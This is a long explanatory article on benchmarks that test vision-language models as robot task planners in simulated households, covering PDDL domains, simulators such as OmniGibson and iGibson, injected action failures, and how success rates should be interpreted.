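# Benchmarks for open-world robot planning with vision-language models

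## What an embodied planning benchmark is

An embodied planning benchmark is a collection of tasks, usually chores in a simulated home or workplace, that measures how well a program chooses a robot's actions. Since 2023, that program has often included a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The VLM makes high-level decisions, such as opening the fridge before reaching for the pie, rather than driving the robot's motors. The benchmark counts how often the robot finishes the chore. Open-world versions include problems during the task, such as a failed grasp, a cup slipping out of the gripper, or a needed object being somewhere that the robot's description of the room leaves out.

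Halving a hard-boiled egg is one of the shortest of these chores and one of five tasks in a small benchmark from *DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024). The robot starts in a kitchen with a carving knife and an egg on the countertop, and its plan has four steps: find the knife, grasp it, find the egg, and cut it.

The kitchen exists only in a simulator, a program that stores the position and condition of every object, computes what each action changes, and draws what the robot's camera would see. Zhang and colleagues used OmniGibson, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a library of 1,000 everyday activities. "Find", "grasp" and "cut" are skills, ready-made actions that the planner calls by name while other software controls the robot's movement.

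Suppose that the VLM itself picks the actions. It receives the camera image, the goal in words and a list of the available skills, and it outputs "find knife". The simulator moves the robot next to the knife and renders a new image. The model then outputs "grasp knife", and the next image shows the knife in the gripper or, if the grasp failed, still on the countertop or on the floor. A model that detects the failure can try again. Once the robot has the knife, the model selects the skill for finding the egg, then the one for cutting it. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models that work from text alone, ends a run when the model outputs "done" or reaches a maximum number of steps, and the software then compares the final state of the simulator with the goal. The same procedure would also work here. Each run is called an episode, and the success rate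 is the share of episodes that end with every goal condition true.

The final check can be very narrow. Stanford's *halve_an_egg-0*, the BEHAVIOR-1K definition of this chore, lists the two half-eggs from the start as future objects. Slicing the egg makes them real, and the goal is that both are real. A robot that knocked the halves onto the floor would still pass, because the goal has no condition on where they end up.

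### The chore as a planning problem

To plan the chore, a program needs the kitchen in symbols. A predicate is a statement about the scene that is true or false, such as ontop(egg, countertop) or inhand(robot, knife). An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the predicates it is meant to make true or false. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), whose *ViPlan* is a later benchmark for VLMs, give the standard definition of a classical planning problem:

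Π = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D = ⟨P, A⟩

D is the domain, which consists of the predicates P and the actions A. I is the initial state and G is the goal. A plan is a list of actions that leads from I to a state in which G holds.

Researchers usually write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Zhang and colleagues published their whole domain file. Its cutting action looks like this, with the variable names spelled out:

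```
(:action cut_into_half
  :parameters (?robot - agent  ?knife - carving_knife  ?food - object)
  :precondition (and (inhand ?robot ?knife)
                     (not (handempty ?robot))
                     (found ?robot ?food)
                     (inview ?robot ?food))
  :effect (halved ?food))
```

The words with question marks are slots. Filling them with a particular robot, knife and egg turns the action into a step in a plan. To compute what a step does, the planner takes the list of facts that are true now, removes those the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted this last convention in *STRIPS*, one of the first robot planners, because otherwise the planner would have had to prove again after every move that each untouched box was still where it had been.

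Applied to the egg, the domain file gives the following sequence.

| Step | What must be true before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find knife | Robot and knife are in the same room | Knife is in view and "found" |
| Grasp knife | Knife is on the countertop, in view and found; hand is empty | Knife is in the hand and off the countertop |
| Find egg | Robot and egg are in the same room | Egg is in view and found; knife is no longer found |
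| Cut egg | Egg is in view and found; knife is in the hand | Egg is halved |

The order matters because "found" means roughly "standing next to", and finding one object means any other object no longer counts as found. A robot that went to the egg first would have to return to it after fetching the knife, for a total of five steps. A classical planner determines the order by searching through possible sequences of actions, and its plan is correct if the domain file and the initial state are correct.

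### Closed and open worlds

That guarantee depends on the closed-world assumption. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as the presumption that "statements that are true are also known to be true", so anything missing from the list of known facts counts as false. This is harmless for a chess program, because the board holds nothing that the program has not recorded, but a kitchen may contain things that a robot has not recorded.

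If a robot drops a knife while trying to grasp it, a planner without a camera still replaces "hand is empty" with "knife is in the hand" in its list of facts. It then sends the robot to the egg and calls for the cut. The simulator rejects the cut because the hand is empty, and the episode ends with the egg whole. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot opens a cabinet to reach a cup, but the door stops halfway and the cup stays out of sight. The planner's list still records the cabinet as open. An unseen shelf can cause a failure before the robot moves. If the only cup is on a shelf that the initial state does not cover, the planner reports that no plan exists, when one look would have been enough to find the cup. Liu, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning*, therefore count deciding what to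 look at as part of open-world planning, alongside ordering the actions.

Ding and colleagues use the word "situation" for an unforeseen state that can stop a plan that normally works. In their example, a robot is about to grasp a cup for drinking water when it detects a fork, a knife and a spoon inside it.

Some situations can be described in the planner's existing vocabulary. The domain file has a predicate for objects on the floor, so after the knife is dropped, the planner can correct the state from a fresh observation and replan from there. A dirty cup is harder if the file has no predicate for dirt, because the planner can't record the dirt even if the robot sees it. Ding and colleagues handled such cases by asking a language model whether the step still made sense and, if it did not, adding a new precondition to the domain, for instance that a cup must be clean before the robot fills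 it. "Open world" covers both kinds of situation, but a benchmark may test only one. Zhang and colleagues let skills fail but kept the vocabulary fixed. They assumed that the robot's own actions cause every situation and left disturbances from people or other robots to future work.

### Three jobs for the model

In the egg episode above, the VLM chose the actions, a role that Merler and colleagues call VLM-as-planner. They tried two forms of it. In one, the model names only the next action. In the other, it writes a complete plan, the robot carries out the first step, and the model writes another complete plan from the new image. Both are closed loop, meaning that the model can revise its choice after each observation. An open-loop model writes its plan once and the robot follows it to the end without looking again, which is a severe handicap when grasps fail.

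A VLM can instead report the state of the scene and leave the choice of actions to a classical planner. Merler and colleagues call this VLM-as-grounder, because the model links the planner's symbols to the camera image. In the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, software looks up the preconditions in the domain file before each action and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is cup inside cabinet?" It sends these to the VLM with a single 256-by-256-pixel image, and the model may answer "yes", "no" or "skip". A "no" changes the planner's list of facts, and the planner computes a new plan from the corrected state. After the action, the software checks its effects the same way. In the egg task, the VLM would have to report whether the egg is now in two halves, and if it is not, the planner can call for another cut. The prompt contains the questions and the image but does not mention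 the chore, so the VLM can answer without information about the robot's goal.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant in which the VLM writes the formal planning problem and a classical planner solves it.

The remaining job is to answer questions about the plan. Ding and colleagues asked a text-only model, for example, whether a robot should still pour water into a broken cup. In some of the rival methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, a VLM judges whether an action is possible in the current situation, or whether the robot has just carried it out successfully. Each question covers a whole action, so the model has to work out what "possible" involves, whereas a grounder judges one predicate at a time. In both of these systems, the answers guide a plan while it is running. A benchmark can also mark such answers against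 a key without running a robot, but a high score is then only weak evidence that a robot would succeed in cutting an egg.

The VLM's job determines which abilities a success rate measures, so two systems could each succeed in 70% of episodes and have almost no abilities in common. A VLM that plans the egg task has to know that cutting requires a knife in the hand. When the VLM is the grounder, the domain file contains that rule, the classical planner applies it, and the VLM only has to recognise a halved egg.

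### From Shakey to vision-language models

Most of these ideas are older than language models. Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms, and they already separated the operator, which the planner reasons about, from the routine that makes the robot move. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they recalled that the state after an action "often differed from the state expected by the planner", so they added an execution monitor. After every step, it checked whether the conditions that the rest of the plan relied on still held, and then continued, repeated a step or replanned. The monitor treated its sensor readings as correct, but a VLM used as the grounder supplies those readings and can get them wrong.

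Simulated households with goals in everyday language came much later. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) collected 2,821 programs for household activities. A program for watching television, for example, might consist of walking to the set, switching it on, walking to the sofa and sitting down. The simulated agent had complete information about the home. In *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a planner with full knowledge of the scene produced the example runs, but the agent under test saw only through its own camera. The first baseline succeeded in fewer than 5% of tasks. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) defined 100 activities by logical start and goal conditions, and Li and colleagues later extended this format to 1,000 activities. The older sets remain in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) includes seven tasks from ALFRED, and its agent receives a list of nearby visible objects along with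 the camera image.

Researchers began using language models as planners in 2022. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) asked models such as GPT-3 for household plans without any extra training. The plans read well, but VirtualHome could execute only 18% of them. Choosing better prompt examples and matching each step to the most similar permitted action raised that to 79%, though human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) used a real robot in a real kitchen. Its system multiplied the language model's estimate that a skill was useful by a separate estimate that the skill would succeed from the current state, then ran the skill with the highest product. The language model itself still received no images, but in 2023 researchers began to provide them. *Grounding Classical Task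 Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023), a forerunner of DKPROMPT, used a VLM to check whether each action in a classical plan had worked.

In June 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 on the egg task and their four other chores. They reported a best accuracy of "less than 65%", although the best average in their table is 66.5%, and took the result as a sign that the benchmark was hard enough to be worth other researchers' time. But the score measures a VLM and a classical planner working together, in a simulator where half of all grasps fail by design. An episode could fail because the model misread its images, the robot repeatedly dropped a knife, or the domain file left something out. A score of 95% would be just as hard to interpret as a measure of the model, since the planner might have done most of the reasoning and the simulator might have supplied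 the facts that were hardest to see.

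## Choosing the simulator, the tasks and the level of action

Much of that ambiguity arises before any model runs. Benchmark designers have to choose a simulator, decide how much of the robot's movement to leave to the model and what to tell it besides showing it an image, and make sure that each task can be done. Merler and colleagues documented all of these decisions for *ViPlan*'s household tasks. Adapting an existing simulator to those tasks took months.

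### The simulator

A benchmark can only score what its simulator tracks. According to *BEHAVIOR*, a simulator for household chores must track properties other than position and be able to determine whether a predicate such as "cooked" is true.

The common choices differ most in how they handle properties such as temperature. In VirtualHome and in AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED, cooking is a predefined action with preconditions and effects, much like an entry in a PDDL domain. When the action runs, the food switches from raw to cooked. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *iGibson 2.0*, the predecessor of OmniGibson, stored a temperature for each object instead and let a nearby stove raise it. The predicate is then a test on the numbers:

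Cooked(egg) is true when T_cooked ≤ T_max < T_burnt

T_max is the highest temperature the egg has reached during the episode, so an egg that cools down stays cooked. One that stays on the stove too long burns, although nobody wrote a "burn" action. Similarly, if the sharp edge of a knife presses on a sliceable object with more than 10 newtons, the simulator replaces the object with two halves in the same place. These side effects are useful in an open-world benchmark because they cause problems the builder did not have to script.

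| Simulator | Object states | Physics and actions | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | Discrete, such as raw or cooked | Predefined actions, plus physical forces | Slower than iGibson in a 2021 rating |
| VirtualHome | Discrete | Predefined actions, plus physical forces | Slower than iGibson in the same rating |
| Habitat (2021) | Position only | Navigation only | Fastest in the same rating |
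| iGibson 2.0 | Continuous temperature, wetness, dust and stains; on or off; sliced | Rigid objects, simple droplets, no cloth at scale | 125 steps per second on average |
| OmniGibson | Similar to iGibson 2.0 | Adds realistic liquids and cloth | 11 to 24 steps per second with all features on |

The 2021 rating comes from iGibson's developers, who had an interest in the result, and it covers a version of Habitat that supported only navigation. Habitat 2.0 later let robots rearrange rigid objects, but Li and colleagues calculated in the BEHAVIOR-1K paper that it could support only 23% of their 1,000 activities. Several of the ten object types that those activities use most are liquids or flexible materials.

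More detailed physics takes longer to compute. Each step of iGibson 2.0 covers a thirtieth of a second, so at 125 steps per second it runs at about four times real time. OmniGibson's steps cover a sixtieth of a second. With everything switched on, it ran at 24 steps per second in a scene with 81 objects and 11 in a house with 621, where one simulated minute would take more than five minutes to compute. Switching off liquids and cloth raised the speed in the smaller scene to 58 steps per second, close to real time. But sixty people rated OmniGibson's images as more realistic, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 5, against about 1.7 for Habitat 2.0, AI2-THOR and iGibson 2.0.

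Merler and colleagues thought OmniGibson's realism would help in testing VLMs, but they chose iGibson 2.0 because OmniGibson requires an Nvidia RTX graphics card, which would have made the benchmark harder for others to use.

A common mistake is to choose a simulator for its visual quality and discover later that it cannot represent the goal. A task to wipe stains off a table cannot succeed if the simulator does not track stains. The logs show that every skill call executes without error, but the goal condition stays false in every episode, whichever model is tested.

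Thresholds cause a less obvious version of this problem. OmniGibson counts a door as open once its hinge has moved past 5% of its range, and an object as in view if a single pixel of it appears in the image. A VLM could reasonably call a door that is 6% open "closed" and be marked wrong. Such disagreements would show up in the logs as errors on the same few predicates for every model. In *ViPlan*, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on "open", "next to" and "reachable", but did better on "holding" and "inside". Merler and colleagues attributed the difference to how much interpretation a relation such as "next to" requires.

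### The level of action

Halving an egg takes four steps if each step is an action like "grasp knife", but a chore could take hundreds or thousands of steps if the model had to send every motor command.

*ViPlan* uses seven high-level skills: navigating to an object, grasping it, opening containers, closing them, and putting something on, inside or next to something else. When the model calls "grasp", the software skips the arm movement and puts the simulator straight into a state in which the robot is holding the object. If the skill's preconditions do not hold, the software leaves the world unchanged and reports to the model that the action failed. A success rate at this level measures how well the model chooses actions, assuming that a competent controller could carry out each one.

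Other benchmarks simulate the arm. In experiments on three BEHAVIOR-1K activities, Li and colleagues used a motion planner, a program that computes collision-free paths. Their "pick" skill moved the gripper above the object, lowered it in a straight line until it touched something, closed it and pulled it back up. With a simulated arm, a grasp can fail for physical reasons, as it would on a real robot, but the motion planner, rather than the model, causes some of the failures. The skill also got the object's exact position from the simulator.

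*CookBench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves part of the movement to the model, which chooses from about 35 actions and sets their parameters, such as moving vertically by 300 pixels. The cooking tasks average about 120 steps, compared with roughly 12 in ALFRED. No existing system could complete the CookBench tasks on its own, so people assisted the models during the tests.

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, went further and removed the navigation skill. Their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, runs in AI2-THOR. The model moves with commands such as "move ahead 0.8 metres" or "rotate left 30 degrees" and chooses the distances and angles itself. It receives the instruction, its past actions and the camera images. In the search task, the model has 30 steps to find an object, approach it and turn until a crosshair in the middle of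 the image lies on it.

They also tested the parts separately. In the alignment task, the robot starts close to a visible object and the model only has to aim the camera. In the navigation task, it has to come within a metre of an object that is visible from the start. The planning task keeps the pick-and-place chores of the interaction task but provides a ready-made navigation function. These are the success rates of six of the 15 models, in percent:

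| Model | Planning (navigation provided) | Interaction (model moves itself) | Navigation | Alignment | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 33.7 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.9 | 36.3 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.4 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.8 | 8.3 | 61.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |

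OpenAI's o3 had the best search result (34.9% in the paper's text, 34.64% in its table). Ten of the eleven proprietary models scored above 50% on planning. Claude 4 Sonnet completed two-thirds of the planning tasks but none of the search tasks. In pick-and-place chores, success fell by about half or more when the models had to navigate on their own, even though they had 30 steps instead of 20. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by contrast, navigated almost as well as o3 but planned only about half as well. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher, so the differences between the columns matter more than the scores.

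To find out what limited the models, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one kind of help at a time. In search tasks, it improved markedly when given a function that aimed the camera at any visible target, or one that teleported the robot to the target. A ready-made list of subtasks helped with pick-and-place but made little difference in search. A text description of everything in view did not significantly improve performance on any task.

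When asked to reason before each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus became better at planning but worse at alignment and navigation. A prompt that works well with skills may therefore be a poor choice for native control.

With native control, poor steering can easily look like poor planning. The logs help to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues found agents that turned 30 degrees left and then 15 degrees right twice, returning to their original heading. Others got stuck in corners and kept colliding with things.

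A high score with high-level skills is not evidence that a robot could do the physical work. Failures at this level also look different in the logs. In *ViPlan*, models often called the same impossible action until the episode ended, or alternated between two impossible actions. Merler and colleagues attributed these loops to the models misdiagnosing why the action had failed. But the models were told only that it had failed, so the terse feedback may have contributed.

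### What the model is told

A little extra information can change a score considerably. *ET-Plan-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on finding objects in simulated homes. GPT-4 succeeded in 79% of episodes without a map and in 91% with a map showing the large furniture. The map also cut the average run from 6.8 actions to 3.8. A real household robot might well have such a map, so it is fair to provide one, but a benchmark that does so measures something different from one that doesn't.

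*ViPlan* gives the model more than a furniture map. Its robot cannot see into a closed drawer or behind itself, so the software takes the missing facts, called privileged information, from the simulator. A VLM that chooses the actions receives these facts as sentences about the objects that are out of view. For a VLM that only reports predicates, the software fills in the hidden ones itself and asks the VLM about those the camera can see. Merler and colleagues wanted to give both kinds of system the same facts and avoid long searches for objects, but they list the arrangement among the benchmark's limitations.

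The model may take information from the text that the builder meant it to get from the images. The log then shows the robot heading for the right drawer before any image has shown what is inside. In NativeEmbodied, the models received no such text, and one typical error was to stop looking too soon. For example, an agent asked how many ladles were in a room answered one when there were two.

If a room contains two books that look the same and the plan refers to "book_2", a VLM cannot tell from the image alone which one is meant. *ViPlan* therefore draws a labelled box around each object that has a duplicate in the scene, and only around those objects. The VLM still has to work out whether the labelled book is on the table or within reach.

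Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench*, a set of planning questions about photographs of real scenes, shows what can happen without labels. One instruction is to put four napkins on a couch. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote "napkin on the table" for all four, and a second model, which had to locate each napkin in the image, picked the same one every time. GPT-5.2 used more specific descriptions, such as "top-left napkin", with the same result. In a log, this looks like a sensible plan in which several steps have the same target and the other objects never move, and it would be a mistake to count it as a planning error.

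### Checking that the tasks can be done

*ViPlan*'s household tasks come from *BEHAVIOR*, which defines each task only by a start and a goal. Merler and colleagues therefore wrote a PDDL domain with the seven skills, then made three splits of 25 tasks each. Simple tasks, such as sorting books or packing food for work, need at least four to six actions. Medium tasks need eight to ten, and hard tasks, such as organising a file cabinet or boxes in a garage, need 11 to 15.

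Under the rules of this domain, a robot needs five actions to move an object from a closed drawer to a table: navigate to the drawer, open it, grasp the object, navigate to the table and put the object down. It has to open the drawer first because it cannot open anything while holding an object. The same task appears in several homes, with different furniture and arrangements.

When a skill moves something, the software picks a random position within the permitted area, which occasionally makes an action fail. Because of this randomness, Merler and colleagues confirmed that each task had a solution by running a classical planner, called an oracle, that received the complete state from the simulator.

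A successful oracle run proves that some sequence of skills reaches the goal, but not that a robot could find that sequence with its camera, because the oracle never uses the camera. *ViPlan* greatly reduces this problem by providing text about hidden objects. A benchmark without such text would also need evidence that the robot can discover what it needs to know, such as a run by a person who sees only the camera images.

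Other benchmark developers have checked their tasks differently. *ET-Plan-Bench* used a language model to write tasks and discarded those that could not run in the simulator. Peng and colleagues had an advanced model try each task five times. People then reviewed the tasks it always failed, removing any that were impossible, and the tasks it always completed, removing any that were too easy. This saves human effort, but removing some of the tasks that the model reliably completes may make the benchmark unfairly hard for it and for similar models.

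If the builder skips the check, an impossible task looks like a very difficult one. In the log, every model fails it, usually at the same point. But a misreading by the VLM can produce a similar dead end. In one *ViPlan* episode, the VLM reported that an orange block was not at the top of its column when it was, so the classical planner could not find a plan. Running the oracle from the true state at that moment would show whether the task or the VLM caused the failure.

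That episode comes from *ViPlan*'s other domain, Blocksworld, a traditional planning problem that avoids most of the household complications. Blocks of equal size, distinguished by colour, stand in four or five columns, and the only action moves a block from the top of one column to another. The simplest problems have three blocks and need three to five moves, while the hardest have six blocks and need eight to 15. Every block is visible in every image, so the model needs no privileged information. In the main experiments, a legal move never fails.

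Common sense is of little use in Blocksworld. Someone who has never seen a particular home can still guess that groceries belong in the fridge, but only the goal and the image indicate where a yellow block should go. The domain therefore tests whether the model reads the image exactly and keeps track of the moves. Its PDDL file also includes "left of" and "right of", which no action uses, and the VLM's answers about them separately measure how well it tells left from right. VLMs that reported predicates did better in Blocksworld, while those that chose actions did better in the household.

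### Question sets without a simulator

Even with skills that skip the arm movement, testing 21 open models on *ViPlan* took about 1,800 hours of GPU time. A set of questions about fixed images is far simpler to run. *Plan-Bench* (2026), for instance, consists of more than 2,500 handwritten questions and answers.

*Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds GroundedPlanBench from 308 scenes in DROID, a collection of videos of real robots at work. Annotators looked at the first frame of each video and wrote a total of 1,009 tasks, along with the correct plans. Some instructions are explicit ("put a spoon on the white plate") and others only imply what to do ("tidy up the table"). The model receives the frame and the instruction and writes a plan using four actions: grasp, place, open and close. It must also give a location for each action,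 either a box around the object or, for placing, a point.

The software compares the answer with the annotators' plan. A box is correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is large enough:

IoU = area shared by the two boxes ÷ total area they cover ≥ 0.5

A placement is correct if the point falls inside the box the annotators drew around the destination. A task succeeds only if every action is correct and in the right order, except that actions the annotators grouped as interchangeable can be done in any order within their group.

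Gemini 3 Flash had the best results. With explicit instructions, it completed 67% of short tasks (one to four actions) and 43% of long ones (nine to 26). With implicit instructions, it completed 18% of the long tasks. GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of the short explicit tasks on its own, but 42% when Embodied-R1, a model trained to point at things in images, supplied the locations. This help eliminated about 40% of GPT-5.2's failures on these tasks, so the 3% alone understates its planning ability.

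This method provides real clutter and lighting at low cost, with no simulator to maintain. But the model's plan is never executed. Grasps cannot fail, and no second image reveals a mistake, so the model has to write as many as 26 actions from one photograph. A cup inside a closed cabinet cannot be a grasp target, because it has no bounding box in the first frame. A workable plan also counts as a failure if the annotators did not foresee it, whereas a simulator accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

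GroundedPlanBench's "task success rate" is the share of tasks for which a model's plan matches the annotators' plan, not the share that a robot would finish. There are no execution logs. The records show only which actions failed to match, and a box drawn slightly too small counts the same as a nonsensical step. On long explicit tasks, 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's actions matched the annotators' plans, but its task success rate was only 43%.

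Jung and colleagues ran a small test on a real robot arm. They trained Qwen3-VL-32B on plans they had extracted automatically from other DROID videos. Its success rate on ten real tasks rose from 10% to 70%, and its score on short explicit tasks in GroundedPlanBench rose from 43% to 59%. Ten real tasks and one model, tested before and after training, are too little evidence to establish how well the question set predicts what a robot will do.

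## Making the domain unfamiliar

An oracle plans with complete knowledge, so an open-world benchmark must withhold some of it. Researchers use "open world" for three ways of doing this. The robot's actions can go wrong, as when it reaches for a cup and knocks it onto the floor. The robot can meet objects, rooms or instructions that were absent from its training. Or part of the current state can be out of sight, such as the inside of a mug it has not looked into yet.

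A benchmark can combine failed actions, new settings and hidden facts, but they call for different abilities. After a failed grasp, the model has to detect the failure and try again. In a new kitchen, it has to apply what it learned about other kitchens. When facts are hidden, it has to look for them before acting and retain what it finds.

### Actions that go wrong

Ding and colleagues collected possible failures by showing 112 crowd workers the steps of 12 dining chores and asking each worker to pick a step and describe something that might go wrong there. They discarded irrelevant answers, such as a glass being green, which left 1,085 situations. Many were near-duplicates, so the team merged them into 12 to 24 distinct situations per chore. The list for serving water includes a broken glass, a faucet with no water and a locked kitchen door.

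In the tests, each action had a 10% chance of running into a situation. A planner that cannot handle situations would therefore complete an eight-action plan with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and a 12-action plan with probability 28%. The closed-world planner that Ding and colleagues tested handled no situations and completed 44.3% of its trials, roughly in line with this calculation. Their system, which consulted GPT-3, completed 67.8% and handled 36.9% of the situations. No system could have handled all of them, because some, such as a power cut, were beyond the robot's skills. The robot also received each situation as a ready-made fact ("cup is broken"), so the tests did not measure perception.

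Zhang and colleagues moved the idea into OmniGibson, where evidence of a problem appears in the camera image. Besides the four-step egg task, they used four chores from BEHAVIOR-1K. Three take eight steps each: bringing in two empty bottles from the garden, heating a frozen pie in the oven, and putting two sticks of firewood on a table. The longest, at 12 steps, is boiling a cup of water in the microwave.

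The robot has ten actions, all simplified. "Find" teleports it to a random free spot near the object, for example, and "fill" adds water directly to the container. Once an action starts, the simulator draws at random whether a situation occurs:

| Action | What can go wrong, with its probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Held object drops on the way (0.1); object is out of view on arrival, or there is no free space near it (not controlled) | 0.9 with an object in hand, otherwise close to 1 |
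| Grasp | Object stays where it was (0.25); object drops nearby (0.25) | 0.5 |
| Place in | Object stays in the hand (0.1); object drops nearby (0.1) | 0.8 |
| Place on | Object stays in the hand (0.1); object drops nearby (0.1) | 0.8 |
| Fill sink | Faucet does not open (0.1) | 0.9 |
| Fill | Container is only partly full (0.05); container drops nearby (0.05) | 0.9 |
| Open | Object stays closed (0.1) | 0.9 |
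| Close | Object stays open (0.1) | 0.9 |
| Turn on | Object stays off (0.1) | 0.9 |
| Cut | Food stays whole and knife stays in the hand (0.25); food stays whole and knife drops nearby (0.25) | 0.5 |

#### The score of a planner that never looks

Zhang and colleagues included a classical planner without a camera, which carries out its first plan to the end as if every action had worked. One failure is normally enough to ruin the episode, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for the separate steps. In the egg task, finding the knife is nearly certain, grasping it works half the time, the robot keeps hold of it on the way to the egg nine times in ten, and the cut works half the time:

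0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23

In the actual trials, the planner succeeded 8 times out of 30, or 27%.

For the boiling task, the paper gives the length of the plan but not the steps. The following is a reconstruction from the domain file, which treats the contents of a closed cabinet as unavailable until the robot opens it:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1. Find cabinet | 1 |
| 2. Open cabinet | 0.9 |
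| 3. Find cup | 1 |
| 4. Grasp cup | 0.5 |
| 5. Find sink | 0.9 |
| 6. Fill sink | 0.9 |
| 7. Fill cup | 0.9 |
| 8. Find microwave | 0.9 |
| 9. Open microwave | 0.9 |
| 10. Put cup in microwave | 0.8 |
| 11. Close microwave | 0.9 |
| 12. Turn on microwave | 0.9 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.17. The planner succeeded in 5 of 35 trials, or 14%. The plan is three times as long as the one for the egg but only slightly riskier, because the egg task has two steps that fail half the time.

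The same method works for the other three chores if putting a bottle on the floor fails as often as putting something on a table. The last column repeats the calculation with every failure probability halved.

| Chore | Calculated | Observed | Calculated, failure rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve an egg | 23% | 8 of 30 (27%) | 53% |
| Boil water | 17% | 5 of 35 (14%) | 45% |
| Cook a frozen pie | 26% | 4 of 30 (13%) | 55% |
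| Bring in bottles | 13% | 3 of 11 (27%) | 41% |
| Store firewood | 13% | 1 of 25 (4%) | 41% |
| Average | 18% | 17% | 47% |

The calculation is rough. It ignores the uncontrolled failures of "find", which would lower the results, and it assumes every situation makes the task fail, which may be too strict. For example, the simulator's listed conditions for filling a cup do not include water in the sink, so a stuck faucet may not have caused a failure. Individual rows differ from the observed rates by up to 14 percentage points, which is unsurprising with so few trials, but the averages almost agree.

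So the builder's settings largely determine this baseline. Halving the failure rates would raise it from about 18% to 47% with no change to the planner. With no failures at all, the blind planner would succeed almost every time, and a camera would barely help. The large gap between 17% and the 66.5% that GPT-4 reached using the method of Zhang and colleagues therefore depends on how often the builder makes the robot drop things.

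A builder can do this calculation before running any model. If the blind planner then scores far from the calculated value, the likely cause is a simulator fault or a situation that does not have its intended effect.

#### Giving every model the same bad luck

Random failures also mean that one model may have an easier run than another. To address this, *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) pairs each clean episode with a disturbed version that has the same starting state and instructions, plus a fixed schedule of errors, such as a failed grasp at a certain stage. Every model faces the same schedule, although an error only occurs if the model reaches that stage and calls a matching skill. The benchmark has 12 families of tasks for one to three robots, and the tasks need between 10 and 90 successful skill calls.

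The pairs make it possible to measure how much of a model's success survives:

conditional robustness = tasks completed in both versions ÷ tasks completed in the clean version

This number can be misleading on its own, since a model that completes only a few easy tasks may keep most of them. When users interrupted one job with another, a small Qwen model that Bernat and colleagues had trained kept a larger share of its clean successes than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but GPT-6.1 Sol completed more of the interrupted tasks. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol failed about a quarter of the clean episodes. The models in this benchmark receive structured text instead of images, so it tests planning and task tracking but not vision.

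Zhang and colleagues had left out changes that the robot does not cause. *From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added them to OmniGibson. Its software tries to introduce two disturbances per episode: one change to the surroundings, such as a cabinet closing again or an object moving, and one failed or degraded action. Each must be relevant to the task, physically plausible and recoverable, which avoids the power-cut problem. GPT-5.4 completed 67% of the 21 test cases and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 76%. However, the software picks disturbances to suit the current state and the action that the model has just proposed. This keeps them relevant to what the model is doing, but it also means that two models may face different disturbances.

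### New objects, scenes and instructions

Whether a kitchen is new to a model depends on the model's training data. Researchers who train their own model can control this exactly by keeping some tasks and scenes out of that data.

Yuan and colleagues divided 104 combinations of task and scene in this way and trained a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters on 73 of them. The model succeeded 88% of the time on new combinations of a familiar task and a familiar scene. Its success rate was 71% with a new scene, 69% with a new task, and 33% when both were new. The last figure amounts to one success in three episodes, which is too few to estimate the size of the drop reliably.

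Bernat and colleagues trained their small Qwen model without a family of packaging tasks. It completed 24% of those tasks, compared with 38% of new tasks from the families it had trained on. They also wrote each episode in three versions that change the names or descriptions of the objects, robots and skills but keep the physical task the same. This varies the instructions without anyone having to build a new room.

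These labels apply only to the model that the researchers trained. For example, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which uses VirtualHome and two other environments, calls domains "unseen" if they were not in the demonstrations its system learned from. GPT-5.4 took the same test as the Qwen model that Yuan and colleagues trained, but their division into seen and unseen scenes does not show what OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on.

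### Facts that the robot cannot see

The simplest way to hide a fact is to put an object behind a door. The builder can also make detection unreliable. In MAGMA-Bench, for example, the skill that lists the objects in a scene sometimes misses one. A later look may reveal it, so a model that takes the first list as complete may leave part of the job undone.

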